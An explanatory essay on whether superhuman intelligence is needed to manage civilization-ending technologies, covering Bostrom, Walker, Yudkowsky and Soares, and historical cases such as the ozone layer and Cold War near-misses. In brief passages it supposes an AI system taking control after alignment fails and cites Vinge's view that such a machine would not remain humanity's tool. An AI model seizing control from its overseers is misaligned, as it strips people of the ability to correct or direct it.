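# Is greater-than-human intelligence needed to manage powerful technologies, and who should hold it?

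## What the question means

Some writers argue that people as they are cannot safely manage technologies able to end civilization, and that something more intelligent will have to help them or take over from them. The philosopher Mark Walker has used this kind of reasoning to argue for creating posthumans, beings with abilities far beyond the present human range. Anyone who accepts that greater intelligence is needed must also ask whether a few people or many should hold it.

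Suppose a biologist finds a cheap way to make a virus that spreads as easily as measles and kills most of the people it infects, and the method needs only equipment that thousands of laboratories already own. Managing that discovery takes several kinds of work. Somebody has to notice the danger before the method is published. Somebody has to develop vaccines faster than the virus could spread. Governments that distrust one another have to agree on who may buy which materials, and keep to the agreement for decades, because the method will remain known. A much more intelligent population would probably design the vaccine faster. It is much less clear that it would keep the agreement any better, and much of the dispute is about which of these jobs is hardest.

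### Risk, intelligence and wisdom

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would kill more people than any disaster on record, but it would not meet this definition if the survivors could rebuild. The argument relies largely on permanence, because people have learned to handle most technologies by trial and error, and they could not recover from an existential catastrophe to try again.

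In this debate, intelligence means the ability to solve cognitive problems. Greater-than-human intelligence is that ability at a level well beyond today's best people and institutions, whatever its source. The comparison includes institutions because a large drug company already solves problems that no single chemist could, yet it has not made anyone safe from engineered viruses.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied most of the vocabulary for this question in *Superintelligence* (2014), but critics have complained that he left "intelligence" vague. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three quite different conceptions of intelligence in the book and no substantial discussion of which one he means. This vagueness can mislead because "good at solving problems", "good at getting its way" and "fit to be in charge" are different properties, and an argument can start with one and end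 with another without anybody noticing.

Wisdom is the property that people most often assume comes with intelligence. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's working definition of wisdom is "the ability to get the important things approximately right". He distinguishes it from intelligence by imagining an organisation that employs a very large number of knowledge workers, coordinates them superbly, and can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology. But the organisation gets a few big questions entirely wrong. For example, it might neglect precautions against existential risks, grow explosively for a short time and then collapse for good. The definition of intelligence doesn't rule this out, so a society with more collective intelligence isn't necessarily wiser, or even better off.

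Bostrom's earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), required a superintelligence to excel at general wisdom, among other things, and excluded companies and the scientific community. Under that definition, any superintelligence is wise, which settles half of the question about managing dangerous technologies, whereas his 2014 usage leaves that half open.

Bostrom's later position makes him awkward to cite in support of the claim. He asks how capable a civilization would have to be to survive and, in the very long run, use most of what the universe offers, if it were a wise singleton. A singleton is his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. "Wise" here means patient and savvy about existential risks, according to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the book. He concludes that present human intelligence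 would be enough. A wise singleton could delay synthetic biology and machine intelligence for as long as it liked while it improved its schools and its methods of collective decision-making. In the case of the virus, it would need only the patience to leave the work undone until it had defences. But humanity, Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence*, is "currently neither a singleton nor (in the relevant sense) wise".

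So the shortage might be of wisdom and coordination rather than intelligence. People who lack both may still need extra intelligence to compensate, and it might even help them become wiser or reach agreement. But those claims need their own arguments, because they don't follow from the definitions.

### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms, and they would help with different parts of a problem like the virus.

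A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom's example, which Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since four hours at that rate contain about four and a half years of thinking. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The rest of the world would not speed up with it, and Bostrom imagines the emulation watching a friend's dropped teacup fall towards the carpet for hours. This form suits long chains of reasoning, such as mathematical proofs, in which each step depends on the one before and few steps have to wait for anything outside the mind. Faced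 with the virus, it might sketch a vaccine in minutes but then have to wait for clinical trials that would seem to it to last centuries.

The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, following the book, defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general fields, vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. Today's scientific community therefore doesn't qualify, though a much larger and better organised one might. Adding members or organising them better can improve such a system, but only experiments can show how far real groups outperform their members. Collective superintelligence suits work that people can divide and do in parallel, such as testing ten thousand candidate antibodies or checking hospital reports from every country for the first unusual cluster of cases.

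Quality superintelligence is the hardest of the three to illustrate, because an example that people could fully understand would hardly qualify. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had already distinguished "weak superhumanity", a fast mind, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind. The difference is usually illustrated by comparison with animals. Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight.

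According to *Superintelligence*, the tasks for this form would have many interlocking parts and no intermediate steps that anyone could check separately, so nobody could solve them piecemeal. Bostrom guesses that they include some strategic thinking, some scientific breakthroughs, and perhaps philosophy, for which he thinks the human cortex may be poorly equipped. Finding an arrangement under which rival states would all give up the dangerous virus research, and none could gain by cheating, could be a problem of this type. People could just as well understand the arrangement quite well already and still fail to carry it out, in which case a better mind would have nothing new to tell them.

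It is unclear how firm the division is. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, points out that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. This suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. The guide offers one possible exception, which is that groups bring together people with different knowledge and methods, but adds that a single fast mind could also try different approaches in turn. Real organisations are also slow. A shop assistant can stop a thief on the spot only because the company planned for theft months or years earlier.

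Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, the tasks it can do as it stands, from its indirect reach, the tasks it could do after building whatever else it needed. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, but they have the same indirect reach because any of them could eventually create the others. This makes the choice of form somewhat less important for a problem that unfolds over centuries, but it helps very little in an epidemic, when the response depends on what a system can do within a month.

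### Where the capability comes from and who controls it

People often ask whether greater intelligence should be "collective or held by a few", which combines two separate questions, where the capability comes from and who controls it. The capability may arise within a single mind, or only when many minds work together. A rough test is whether one mind, separated from the rest, still outperforms the best people alive. The holders of the capability are the people or bodies that decide how it is used. Capability is concentrated when there are very few holders and spread when there are many who act independently. Each of the four combinations of source and control has a plausible example.

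| Source of the capability | Concentrated control | Spread control |
|---|---|---|
| A single mind | A small elite of enhanced people | Enhancement open to everyone |
| Many minds together | A company running a million AI copies | A worldwide network that grows more capable together with all its users |

The everyday phrase obscures the company's cell in the table. The intelligence of a million copies of an AI system, each no better than a good human researcher, would be as collective as a university system's, but one board of directors would decide what they worked on. The copies might also work together unusually well, because they could avoid the differences of purpose that greatly hamper human groups. *Superintelligence* uses the term "copy clan" for a group of identical or nearly identical programs that share a goal. If each copy were far beyond any human researcher, the company would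 belong in both rows of the table, and control would be just as concentrated.

If enhancement were open to everyone, each enhanced person would be more capable alone, and nobody would direct them all. If it reached only a few, the greater intelligence would still come from individuals, but those few would control it. This worried one of Vinge's informal readers, who remarked that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also saw that collective tools need not spread control. He proposed software to help teams think together, but warned that in a political setting it would enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

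The distinction matters because evidence about source is easily mistaken for evidence about control. If many laboratories working together would find a vaccine sooner than one, that is a reason to build a network of laboratories, but not to let each of them decide independently whether to make the virus. The reverse mistake is also possible. The danger of having too many parties independently control a lethal technology is a reason not to spread control of it, but it doesn't show whether the best advice comes from one mind or from a million.

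The table omits the possibility that the AI system itself is in control, rather than the company with its million copies. This would happen if alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims that its designers or users intend, failed badly enough. Vinge thought this likely for any machine that far surpassed people. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

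### How the idea developed

The worry that people cannot manage their own technology is older than any serious prospect of thinking machines. In *Can we survive technology?* (*Fortune*, 1955), the mathematician John von Neumann argued that the trouble came from technology's growing scale on a finite planet, not from accidents or human error. Industrial technology had made everything faster except people's reactions and habits, so the extra speed was used to make each operation affect a larger part of the earth in the same time. For two centuries new territory had absorbed the strain, but by the 1950s technology was reaching the limits of the planet. With nuclear weapons, even a minor invention might decide a war before anyone could devise a countermeasure.

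Von Neumann had no scheme for getting out of this. *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* reproduces a passage in which the only safeguard he could see was a sequence of "small, correct decisions", made day to day or year to year. His closing lines, which appear in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, list the human qualities required: "patience, flexibility, intelligence". He was asking for qualities that people already had, and he found the record of earlier tests mildly encouraging.

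In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the United States Air Force's research office, the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving complex problems. He argued that the complexity of human problems was growing faster than population or output, and that the problems were becoming more urgent as they became more global. He doubted that native intelligence was what held people back. People solve problems with the help of artifacts, language, methods and training, and Engelbart wanted to redesign this whole system around the computer without changing the brain. For example, an architect could try out a building on a screen and call up any view of it while a computer "clerk" did the calculations. Engelbart expected intellectual effectiveness to improve about as much as personal travel had since the days of the horse and the sailing boat.

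In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, and so would design even better ones. Vinge took up this passage in 1993 and predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive. He listed four ways it could happen: computers "wake up", computer networks wake up together with their users, people and machines become closely linked, or biology improves the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building machines from scratch, but admitted he could not show it. Humans have an evolutionary history of deadly competition, and a mind built from scratch might be more benign.

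By the time of *Superintelligence*, greater-than-human intelligence, which had been proposed as a way to manage powerful technologies, had become one of the technologies that needed managing. Bostrom compares humanity, facing the prospect of machines that rapidly improve themselves, to small children playing with a bomb, each with a separate trigger. The sensible thing would be to put the bomb down and get the nearest adult, but he sees no one who could take that role.

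## The argument that human intelligence is not enough

The children in Bostrom's comparison might still put the bomb down without help. The argument that people cannot do the equivalent, and so need something more intelligent, has four premises and a conclusion.

1. As science and technology advance, more and more people and groups become able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Some errors with these technologies are final, so nobody can learn from them.
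3. Avoiding such errors takes more foresight than present people and institutions have.
4. Relinquishment, deliberately not developing the dangerous technologies, will not hold.
5. Therefore people need greater-than-human intelligence to manage these technologies safely.

Few writers defend every step of the argument, and some who want more intelligent people reject one of its premises. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. People who lack foresight might still manage powerful technologies by watching one another more closely or making treaties that are harder to break. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think people's moral shortcomings are the more serious problem. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that people can't manage these technologies without greater intelligence, and this is much harder to support than the claim that greater intelligence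 would help.

### How destructive power spreads

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) offers a simple model in which people build more powerful tools as they understand the world more deeply, and these tools raise both the most good and the most harm that an ordinary person or small group can do. So far, that harm has been far too small to threaten humanity. Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway, a national tragedy that did not endanger civilization. Nielsen asks whether a small group will ever be able to endanger it.

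A "recipe for ruin" is Nielsen's term for a simple, cheap set of instructions that a small group of typical education and means could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen expects that somebody will eventually find one, because discoveries about matter have greatly surprised people before. An atomic bomb can destroy a city by bringing together two inert lumps, each small enough for one person to carry. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US Navy's weapons well, was certain that the bomb would never go off. Researchers have also accidentally made mousepox, a relative of smallpox, far deadlier.

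Nielsen presents this expectation as an opinion. He suspects that people's answers depend on their training, since physicists and chemists have a sense of how much may remain undiscovered in the physical world and many economists do not. He also notes that the same recipe can be ruinous in some circumstances and harmless in others. A pathogen that would devastate one population does little to one that is already immune, and long-range missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield is built first. Some recipes might be so hard to defend against that only stopping the research would help, and his more plausible example is easily made, self-replicating nanomachines. For other recipes, the danger depends on whether defences keep up, which the model leaves out.

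The number of actors matters even if each of them is very unlikely to do anything terrible. Suppose that $N$ actors each have a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that none of them does is $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the probability of at least one actor misusing a powerful technology approaches one as the number of actors increases.

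| Number of actors | Chance for each actor, per year | Chance that at least one acts, per year | Chance of no catastrophe in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | about 0.1% | about 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1% | about 37% |

Each of the ten thousand actors is a hundred times safer than each of the ten, but there are a thousand times as many of them, so their combined yearly risk is ten times higher. Risk also accumulates over time. If the ten actors' yearly risk stayed the same for a thousand years, their chance of avoiding a catastrophe would also fall to 37%. For a civilization to last, the yearly risk therefore has to keep falling, even if it is already small.

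Nobody has measured these probabilities, and real actors are not independent, because one actor's behaviour gives information about how others will behave. If all ten thousand laboratories relied on the same safety software and could fail only when it failed, they would be no more dangerous than a single laboratory, and the yearly risk would be one in a million. Uncertainty about the technology itself also affects the long-run risk. Suppose the technology is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a yearly risk of 2%. The risk in the first year is still 1%, but the chance of getting through a century is about 57%, not 37%, because in half of the cases there was never any danger. Imitation increases the risk. Bostrom expects that after one attack with a new weapon, the idea would occur to many more people, which would raise everyone's $p$.

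The table also assumes all actors are equally dangerous, but one reckless group with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year is as dangerous as all ten thousand careful ones combined. The formula is a good reason to think that spreading a lethal capability is dangerous, but its dates and percentages are not reliable.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial inventions, and some grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people can't uninvent a technology.

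To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. Suppose that the physicist Leo Szilard, who had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a bomb needed only glass, a metal object and a battery. If he kept his reasons to himself, he would persuade few colleagues to stop publishing, and if he explained them, he would spread the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but then hundreds of expelled students would try to work out why. Sooner or later the secret would get out, and some people would use it out of hatred, for extortion, or just to see what would happen.

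The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition, roughly the present world order, has three features. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. And people have the usual wide range of human motives, so many actors follow their own interests and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

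Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. A disaster of that size need not be an existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if humanity would survive every black ball. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

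He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could expose civilization.

| Vulnerability | Bostrom's illustration | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Easy nuclear weapons | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with apocalyptic motives are enough |
| Type 2a | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to reply | A few powerful states have strong incentives to do something devastating |
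| Type 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful action, and the harm adds up |
| Type 0 | A physics experiment that sets off the conversion of ordinary matter into "strange" matter | Responsible people go ahead because they have misjudged the risk |

He describes two general remedies, extremely effective policing within states and effective governance above them. The policing would take the form of a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers look at anything suspicious. If this cost about $140 per person a year, watching the whole world would take less than 1% of world output. For states, he writes that with effective global governance "the solution becomes trivial", because the governing body would forbid them to use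 the technology destructively. Under the hypothesis, one superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

These remedies mostly require power rather than greater intelligence. The Panopticon requires cameras, staff and obedience, and Bostrom thinks a state making full use of today's technology could already deal with a considerable part of the Type 1 problem. A lack of understanding is not the main obstacle to global governance either. In the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, but no one could enforce a treaty on them, and they disarmed only to a limited extent.

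Intelligence would matter most for Type 0, where even perfectly coordinated actors would go ahead because they are mistaken about the danger. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Further calculations indicated that it would not, and luckily they were correct. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new thermonuclear bomb would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in it would contribute. Someone with a better grasp of the physics might have caught the error. Intelligence would also help in choosing which research to slow down and which defences to speed up, and in designing a surveillance system that nobody could use without the consent of several independent parties. But Bostrom treats these as difficult tasks for people, and does not say that people are incapable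 of them.

He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which in a population of eight billion would be over eight thousand people. He suggests that halving their number might cut the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be, and so whether it would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilization. Halving the residual makes a difference only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, a halving covers about 0.3 of a step, so the chance that it matters is about 10% if the uncertainty covers three steps and 5% if it covers six. A programme that made most people kinder but left a few thousand unchanged would therefore do very little against this danger.

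### The alchemists' mistake

The claim that some errors are final nearly follows from the definition of an existential catastrophe. It is harder to show that people lack the foresight to avoid such errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that people lack this foresight for one technology, AI systems much more intelligent than people. They make the argument in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

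Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's AI alignment researchers to the alchemists, who were sure they were close to turning lead into gold. It should be possible to tell a feeling of great alchemical insight from knowledge that really transmutes metals, but the alchemists weren't skilled enough to do it and were reliably fooled. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think alignment is unsolvable, but they consider people's belief that they have solved it poor evidence of a solution.

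Researchers can recognise most good solutions and still be wrong most of the times they feel certain. Suppose, for illustration, that ten out of every thousand proposed solutions would work, and that researchers feel certain about nine of them. They also feel certain about one in five of the 990 that would fail, which makes 198. They are then right in only 9 of the 207 cases where they feel certain, or about 4%. They could be right nine times in ten without having any more good ideas, but they would have to get much better at recognising bad ones, feeling certain about only one of the 990 that would fail.

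In most fields people can tolerate this weakness, because experiments expose their mistakes and few people die from them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that with superintelligent AI the first serious mistake would kill everyone. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and might stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. As evidence that this is possible, they point out that Einstein reached general relativity from a few faint clues, long before clocks on satellites made its effects plain. But Einstein also spent his last decades on a unified theory that never worked, so exceptional intelligence did not give him a reliable sense of when he was right.

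The history of chemistry can also support the view that better methods can achieve what Yudkowsky and Soares think requires greater intelligence. Chemists in 1900 were probably not born much cleverer than alchemists in 1600, but they had purer substances and accurate balances, and they published results that others could repeat. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that those methods rely on many harmless failures, which alignment does not permit. If failures in weaker AI systems give fair warning of how stronger ones would fail, people can go on learning by trial and error for some time. Without that warning, they may be as poorly equipped for alignment as the alchemists were for chemistry.

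Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the premise that relinquishment will fail, at least for AI. They first want the companies building the most advanced systems shut down, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work on the problem and could not win a race against companies that carried on. Of the several options they would like humanity to explore, they currently find enhancement the most promising, but they are unsure it would work. They propose it as a way to use the time a ban would provide, so anyone who thinks such a ban is impossible cannot rely on their argument.

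### Walker's three choices

Mark Walker makes a broader case in "Ship of Fools", an article for the online magazine *Global Spiral*. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Global Spiral Publishes Ten Defenses of Transhumanism* (2009) lists it among ten replies to critics of transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to improve human biology. First Things' *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?* reproduces Walker's central claim that although creating posthumans may be a very dangerous experiment, not trying is even more dangerous, because a future with only humans in it will probably end in extinction.

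He reaches this conclusion by comparing three courses. In the first, humanity could keep developing new technologies without changing human nature. The techniques that produce new medicines would also produce new weapons, and more and more people would be able to use them.

Humanity could instead give up the dangerous technologies. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, quotes Walker's reasons for doubting that this is feasible. To be completely safe from genetic engineering, people would have to destroy its tools and the knowledge of it everywhere. Walker compares this with the American prohibition of alcohol, which failed partly because so many people knew how to brew and could easily get the equipment. He adds that no country with advanced genetic technology would disarm without good assurance that all the others were doing the same.

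The remaining option is to create beings who are both smarter and more virtuous than humans. Walker argues that fears about the misuse of technology are ultimately fears about "stupidity or viciousness". Posthumans would have less of each, he argues, so they would be the best candidates to lead civilization through the danger.

A critic in The New Atlantis remarks that this comes close to a tautology. Smarter and more virtuous beings would of course act more wisely and virtuously, but that assumes the project succeeds in producing them. For illustration, suppose humanity has a 60% chance of surviving if it carries on as now, a 90% chance if it creates posthumans who turn out well, and a 30% chance if they turn out badly. The attempt is then worth making only if it is more likely than not to succeed, and Walker would need evidence that it is.

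Walker's partial answer, according to the critic, is that posthumans would probably not have much more capacity for evil than people already have or soon will. If that is right, a failed attempt would leave humanity no worse off than not trying, and even a small chance of success would justify the attempt. The critic doubts this too, thinking that neuroscience could open new ways to inflict pain and degradation and that some transhumanists have ambitions for nature itself that go far beyond destroying a civilization. Walker expects posthumans to lead human civilization, but they might replace it instead. Even if posthumans meant well, people might understand their kindness no better than a cat understands why its owner limits its food.

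A reader commenting on the article asked why the most intelligent, wise and good people don't already run the world, and why artificially created ones would be more likely to. Walker may be right that better leaders would make better decisions, but he still has to explain how they would come to lead. The same reader complained that Walker never says how posthumans would stop a malicious amateur from releasing a virus. A few wise posthumans among ten thousand people able to make one would leave $N$ in the formula almost unchanged.

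Verdoux defends Walker's conclusion without the usual transhumanist optimism. He accepts that making posthumans would raise the chance of self-annihilation, but argues that the alternatives would raise it more, which makes transhumanism the safest of several unsafe routes. He calls this position "rational capitulationism". He prefers posthumans because he sees the main obstacle to guarding against the worst disasters as cognitive, since human knowledge has grown so fast that each person now understands a smaller share of it. He also argues that a ban on altering people would drive the work underground, where amateurs would do it less safely than professionals in a laboratory. In *Rational Capitulationism*, a shorter account by the same author under another name, Torres (2009) describes the endorsement as tentative.

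Some of Verdoux's evidence that the danger is growing is weak. Verdoux counts one or two categories of existential risk before 1945 and 23 afterwards, but a longer list doesn't necessarily mean greater danger overall. The other evidence is a set of expert guesses, including the philosopher John Leslie's 30% chance of extinction within 500 years and Bostrom's figure of at least 25% within 100. Spread evenly over those periods, Leslie's figure comes to about 0.07% a year and Bostrom's to about 0.3%, so two writers who both took the danger seriously differed by a factor of four. Verdoux concedes in a note that people who expect disaster may be more likely to write books about it. Torres adds that defences might grow as fast as the risks.

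An argument by elimination can also fail by leaving out an option. Bostrom agrees with Walker that giving up technology in general is hopeless, and adds that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he thinks it sensible to give up particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make nuclear weapons easier to produce. He also suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers don't need their own synthesis machines, and screening people who apply to work in certain laboratories. Such measures would fail against a weapon made from glass and batteries, but they might give society several years to prepare something better against a technology that still requires rare skills or equipment.

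Walker's doubts about bans also count against his own proposal. If the knowledge and equipment of genetic engineering are too widespread to suppress, the techniques for making posthumans will probably be too. Someone who wanted clever and obedient soldiers could use those techniques, and Walker would have no way to ensure that only virtuous posthumans were made.

### Useful or necessary

Greater intelligence is necessary only if nothing else people could realistically do would lower the danger enough. Most of the evidence for the argument supports the weaker claim that greater intelligence would be useful for lowering the danger.

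In the earlier example, ten thousand actors together create a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe. Suppose that half of this risk comes from mistakes and half from malice, and that greater intelligence prevents nine mistakes in ten but has no effect on malice. The yearly risk falls to 0.55%, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for a century rises from 37% to 58%. If the authorities could instead reduce the number of actors to one hundred, without making anyone more intelligent, the chance would rise to 99%. Whether they could do so depends on the technology. For Bostrom's hypothetical weapon made with glass and batteries, it would take something like the Panopticon.

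Bostrom believes that strong policing and global governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities and make it safe to continue technological development. If he is right, and if people of ordinary intelligence could build both without creating a tyranny, then greater intelligence is not needed to manage most of the dangers he describes. A defender of the argument can reply that people will never build them. But the defender would then be claiming that people lack the ability to create the necessary institutions, and would have to support that claim with evidence from their record of creating institutions.

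More intelligence can also add to the danger it is supposed to control. Nielsen expects superintelligent AI to speed up the discovery of recipes for ruin, and he points out that a perfectly obedient system would be terrible in the hands of a doomsday cult. He adds that intelligence augmentation might help against a rogue AI system but still create new risks of misuse. He also says that if such AI were not on the horizon, he would probably leave the whole problem to future generations, because people have coped surprisingly well with the problems that science and technology have created. In that case, he seems to think, ordinary human abilities might have been enough for a good while longer.

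It is especially hard to show that greater intelligence is necessary because the answer depends on how much time there is. If a catastrophe is only a few years away, enhanced people will arrive too late, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop AI development first. If humanity can hold a dangerous technology back for as long as it likes, ordinary researchers may eventually solve the problem, as Bostrom thought a wise singleton could with no more than present human intelligence. Enhancement is necessary only if there is enough time to produce more capable minds but not enough for ordinary ones to succeed, or if ordinary minds could never solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment may be such a problem, since there is no guarantee that every problem in nature is within human reach. But nobody has shown that alignment is beyond ordinary minds, and a long record of failure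 wouldn't show it, since chemistry proved to be within human reach after alchemists had failed for centuries.

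## How existing institutions have handled dangerous technologies

People of ordinary intelligence have handled dangerous technologies better than the argument for greater intelligence might suggest. They stopped making nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, eradicated smallpox, and have gone about eighty years without a nuclear war. They also banned biological weapons, but one of the treaty's sponsors secretly broke it from the start. If people fail because they lack intelligence, the failures should mostly involve problems that nobody could solve.

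### The ozone layer and smallpox

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, a drop that no computer model had predicted.

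Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, thirteen years after the first warning. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Amendments soon turned the cut into a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. The rich countries paid into a fund that helped the others switch. Production of the controlled chemicals has since fallen by about 99%. In 2022 a scientific assessment for the United Nations projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic.

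In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. Scientists could detect the cheating without inspecting factories because the gas shows up in air samples taken thousands of kilometres away.

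The eradication of smallpox shows that people can carry out a difficult worldwide project, but smallpox was a natural disease, and holding back a tempting technology takes a different skill. The World Health Organization began its intensified campaign in 1967, when smallpox infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year, and aimed to finish within ten years. The first plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of the population, but field workers found that tracking down each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it worked better. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, less than a year behind schedule, and the campaign cost about $300 million. The following year, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the virus and died.

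In both cases people had years to notice and correct important early mistakes. The scientists had not foreseen the ozone hole, and the health officials had started with an inferior strategy.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

After the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946, states managed nuclear weapons through deterrence and partial treaties. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and American promises to defend allies probably both helped limit the spread, though nobody can say how much. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and no state has used one in war since August 1945.

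At least twice, this outcome seems to have depended on one officer's judgement. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, who was aboard, later recalled that the captain, out of contact with Moscow, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and that a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him. Other veterans have doubted that the captain came so close to firing.

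On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing, so he reported a false alarm, though he wasn't sure. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the false alarm. More capable engineers might have foreseen the reflections. But Petrov's decision took common sense and nerve, and a more intelligent officer who trusted the computer would have been more dangerous.

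The Biological Weapons Convention has a much worse record. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, with the Soviet Union as one of its three depositary governments. It bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet government secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and employed tens of thousands of people. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the Soviet Union also turned the smallpox virus into a weapon, although it had proposed eradicating the disease in 1958 and donated much of the vaccine.

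In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and leading expert on biological weapons, found that story plausible in the 1980s. He and his colleagues could visit the city only after the Soviet Union collapsed. They plotted where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, had told the British about the biological weapons programme, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted it. Meselson didn't need greater intelligence to solve the problem once he knew where the victims had been.

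### Whether accidents are normal

Arkhipov and Petrov may have been lucky exceptions, or they may have acted as a well-run organisation should expect its staff to act. Two groups of researchers have disagreed about the broader question.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows quickly from another, with no slack to stop and improvise. A nuclear power station has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely disrupts the others, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple enough for its operators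 to understand.

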